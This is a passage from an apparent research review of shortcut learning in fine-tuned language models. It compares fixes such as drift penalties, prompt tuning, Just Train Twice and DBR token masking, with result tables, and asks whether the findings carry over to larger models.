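| Capitals | Gemma | 37.4 | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 14.0 | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 11.5 | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 15.0 | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 13.0 | 81.3% | 91.3% |

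Singh argues that the speaker prefix did little harm because it stayed separate from the task direction, even though it was almost perfectly decodable, so the penalty had nothing to fix. After ordinary training, CDRE in Llama was 0.28 for capitals and 0.007 for the prefix.

The results only partly support this. The prefix produced almost as large a gap as word overlap, so the models were clearly using it. The CDRE values for these two shortcuts also overlap in Singh's plots for the deeper layers, mostly around 0.1, but the penalty helped with only one of them. Capitals may have done more harm for a simpler reason. The most common version of SST-2 is in lower case. If Singh used that version, every "shortcut-free" test sentence looked like a positive training example, and a model that relied on capitals would have labelled them all positive.

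The gains also need replication. All four are exactly 10.0 points, an odd coincidence across two models and two tasks. An appendix describes runs with other random seeds, but they are labeled "illustrative" in the plots, so it is unclear how much independent evidence they provide. For now, Khan and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can encode a shortcut without following it.

Words can strongly influence a representation even when they are hard to decode from it. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared most of its words but differed in meaning. A layer passed the test if it placed the sentence and its paraphrase closest together. The middle layers failed most often, and they were also where a probe had the most difficulty identifying individual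 tokens.

### Training against the shortcut

Chew and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by limiting how far fine-tuning can move a model from its pretrained state. They call these methods NFL, short for "don't forget your language". Besides freezing the model, they tested three less drastic versions. The first penalises changes in each token's output vector, measured by cosine distance. The second penalises changes in the weights by adding Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ₀)² to the loss, where θᵢ₀ is a weight's pretrained value. The third, prompt tuning, freezes the model and trains a set of extra input vectors along with the classifier.

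In the table, "biased" test data has the same link between word and label as the training data. "Unbiased" test data consists of texts that contain a spurious word but no longer have that link. For Jigsaw, Chew and colleagues made the word "people" a perfect sign of toxicity.

| Training method | Amazon, biased | Amazon, unbiased | Jigsaw, biased | Jigsaw, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
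| Frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on output changes | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Penalty on weight changes | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

None of these methods requires knowing the spurious word. The weight penalty looks like the best compromise, since it lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on biased Amazon reviews and 1.7 on Jigsaw. Even these drops overstate the harm, because any model that stops using the shortcut loses the accuracy it provided on biased data. Chew and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by comparing accuracy on biased and unbiased Amazon data across seven settings, then used the same value for Jigsaw. Without unbiased data, an engineer would have to guess or borrow a setting.

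Less drift did not always make a model more robust. "Movie" had a lower spuriousness score with the output penalty (2.3) than with the weight penalty (4.8), but the weight penalty gave better accuracy on unbiased reviews. LoRA also restricts how a model can change, and it did not stop models from relying on injected dates. One difference is that many Amazon reviews contain neither "movie" nor "book", so the model has to learn sentiment to classify them. When a date marks every text of one class, the model can rely on the date alone, so limiting drift would probably help less.

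Singh's penalty requires knowing the shortcut in advance, because someone has to label examples for the shortcut probe. Judging from the reported gaps, the penalty lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points when the shortcut worked. Singh compared it with Just Train Twice, which needs no such labels. That method trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the training examples the first model got wrong. With capitals as the shortcut, Llama made only 7 errors on 10,000 training examples, so the method had very little to reweight.

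A fourth approach masks tokens in the input. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) first trains an ordinary BERT classifier and uses its gradients to find the three tokens in each example that contribute most to the correct label. A small second classifier then predicts the label from those three tokens alone. The more confident it is, the more likely the method is to mask them. Finally, a new model trains on the masked and unmasked versions of each example, with a penalty when its predictions for the two differ. The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, which is why the method is called "divergence-based regularization".

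| Training data | Ordinary test, before → after | Test where common shortcuts fail, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 84.5% → 84.5% | HANS: 62.4% → 68.6% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 85.6% → 86.4% | Symmetric, version 1: 55.1% → 59.2% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 91.0% → 90.7% | PAWS: 33.5% → 41.8% |

DBR needs no list of spurious tokens and barely reduces performance on ordinary test data. But an influential token is not necessarily spurious, and the tokens DBR most often selected for contradictions in MNLI included "not", "no" and "never". On all three tasks, always masking the three tokens gave worse results than masking them selectively.

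DBR's gains are also modest. In the experiments of Tu and colleagues, replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-base improved accuracy on HANS by about twice as much as DBR did. But HANS and PAWS mainly test word overlap, so they only indirectly test a method that masks individual tokens. A planted date or actor's name would test it more directly.

### Do these findings apply to larger models?

The evidence for the fixes comes from models with at most about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues tested only BERT-base. Chew and colleagues found that the same penalty left a smaller gap in models with better pretraining, but all three of their models were base-sized.

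Part of the mechanism should carry over to larger models because it follows from how transformers work. Information about a date still starts at the date's own position, and attention has to move it to wherever the model produces its answer. Larger models also remain sensitive to individual words. Rizwan and colleagues studied several, including embedding models with 8 and 12 billion parameters trained specifically to represent meaning. These did almost perfectly when the distractor changed a name, but often failed when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or the relation between two objects. Instruction tuning improved the later layers of ordinary language models but did not remove the problem.

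This sensitivity also affects model editing. When Rizwan and colleagues edited a fact stored in a model, the edit changed the top prediction for 57% of unrelated prompts with similar wording and 49% of those with different wording. Their tests concern words shared between sentences, so they don't show that a large model would learn a planted token as easily as GPT-2 did.

Disabling a few heads is the fix least likely to work in larger models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) traced how models with 7 to 27 billion parameters rate texts. The larger ones send the same judgement along several equivalent routes, so the most important connections varied with the examples used to find them. If shortcuts behave the same way, blocking one route may leave others that still carry the token's influence. This problem already occurred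 with heads in Laya, which has only 421 million parameters, although blocking a whole band of layers still worked.
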